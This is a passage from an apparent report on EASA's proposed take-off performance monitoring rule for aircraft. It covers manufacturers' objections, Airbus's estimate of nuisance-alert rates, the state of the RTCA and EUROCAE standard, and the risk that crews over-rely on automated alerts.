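At EASA's workshops, Airbus, Boeing and Embraer supported the aims, but makers of smaller aircraft were less keen. ATR, Dassault, De Havilland and Textron pointed out that many of their aircraft offer pilots no reduced thrust, or only a fixed reduction, and so are less exposed to errors in setting it. De Havilland could not see a business case for its DHC-8 turboprop, and ATR said its avionics would be near the limit of their capacity. In response, EASA dropped the acceleration function for such aircraft but kept the position checks, because any aircraft can take off from the wrong place.

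Airbus told the standards committee in April 2025 that current technology might not be able to meet EASA's draft. A monitor's model of the aircraft will not match the flight manual exactly, and each mismatch can produce a nuisance alert, one caused by the calculation when nothing is wrong.

Minutes of the October 2025 meeting, published by RTCA (2026), include an Airbus estimate of how common nuisance alerts could be. Ordinary weight errors on the A350 change the take-off distance by roughly 10 per cent either way. On about 30 per cent of flights, the runway is only just long enough under the rules, which allow for an engine failure. A monitor that used those distances without any margin would overestimate the distance needed about half the time, so it would give nuisance alerts on half of the flights with only just enough runway, or 15 per cent of all flights. A pilot who makes 400 take-offs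 a year would get 60 such alerts, and crews would stop taking them seriously.

Adding a margin solves this problem but lets more real errors through. The committee also disagreed about which errors deserve an alert. Boeing's representative thought there should be no alert if the take-off is safe, for example because the runway is very long. The ALPA pilot wanted an alert whenever performance was far from the plan. The pilot has the better case for speed errors, because an aircraft that raises its nose at 129 knots instead of 150 can strike its tail on a runway of any length.

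### Where the rule stands

EASA expected to change its rules for new designs in mid-2026 and the regulation for aircraft in production to be published at the end of that year. The regulation would take effect 20 days after publication, which would make the system compulsory on newly built aircraft from early 2033. In January 2026 EASA had not yet responded to the comments on its proposal, and its web page on the proposal mentions no decision to adopt it. EASA must also send the European Commission a formal opinion for the regulation. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) forecasts fewer such opinions because of a new drive for simpler rules, though EASA won't necessarily drop this one.

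The technical standard is not finished either. An earlier European group gave up in 2015, partly because the technology was immature. RTCA's committee SC-244 and working group WG-129 of its European counterpart, EUROCAE, took up the work in 2024. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) sets publication for June 2027. The agenda for August 2026, in RTCA's *11th Meeting* (2026), still lists the alerts and the minimum accuracy for discussion.

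Other regulators are waiting for the standard. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has not decided whether to require the system. The FAA told the committee in 2025 that limits on new American rules might leave it relying on a European requirement, while it encouraged airlines to use the system voluntarily.

### Who still checks

The committee intends the system to supplement the crew's checks, not replace any of them. Task demand would then stay the same on most flights and rise on some aircraft. ATR expects that its pilots would have to enter the runway, wind and temperature by hand for the monitor. If they copied these from the tablet, any errors in them would carry over to the monitor.

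Embraer's representative described a different outcome, in which the system will probably do "what the 2nd crew member is now supposed to do", which is to check the data the other pilot enters. This would reduce the second pilot's workload but remove a check that can use sources the system does not have, such as a conversation with the loading staff.

EASA's draft allows the system to fail without any indication up to once in 1,000 flight hours, because it classes such a failure as minor. That is reasonable as long as crews keep checking for themselves. The students in Skitka's study who had an automated aid did not, and when it failed to announce an event, they missed it far more often than students who had no aid. A crew could likewise rely on the alerts instead of checking. With the freight missing from the loadsheet, none of the three Airbus functions would be likely to give a warning,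 and pilots who took that as confirmation of the figures would have less reason to ask why such a full aircraft was so light.
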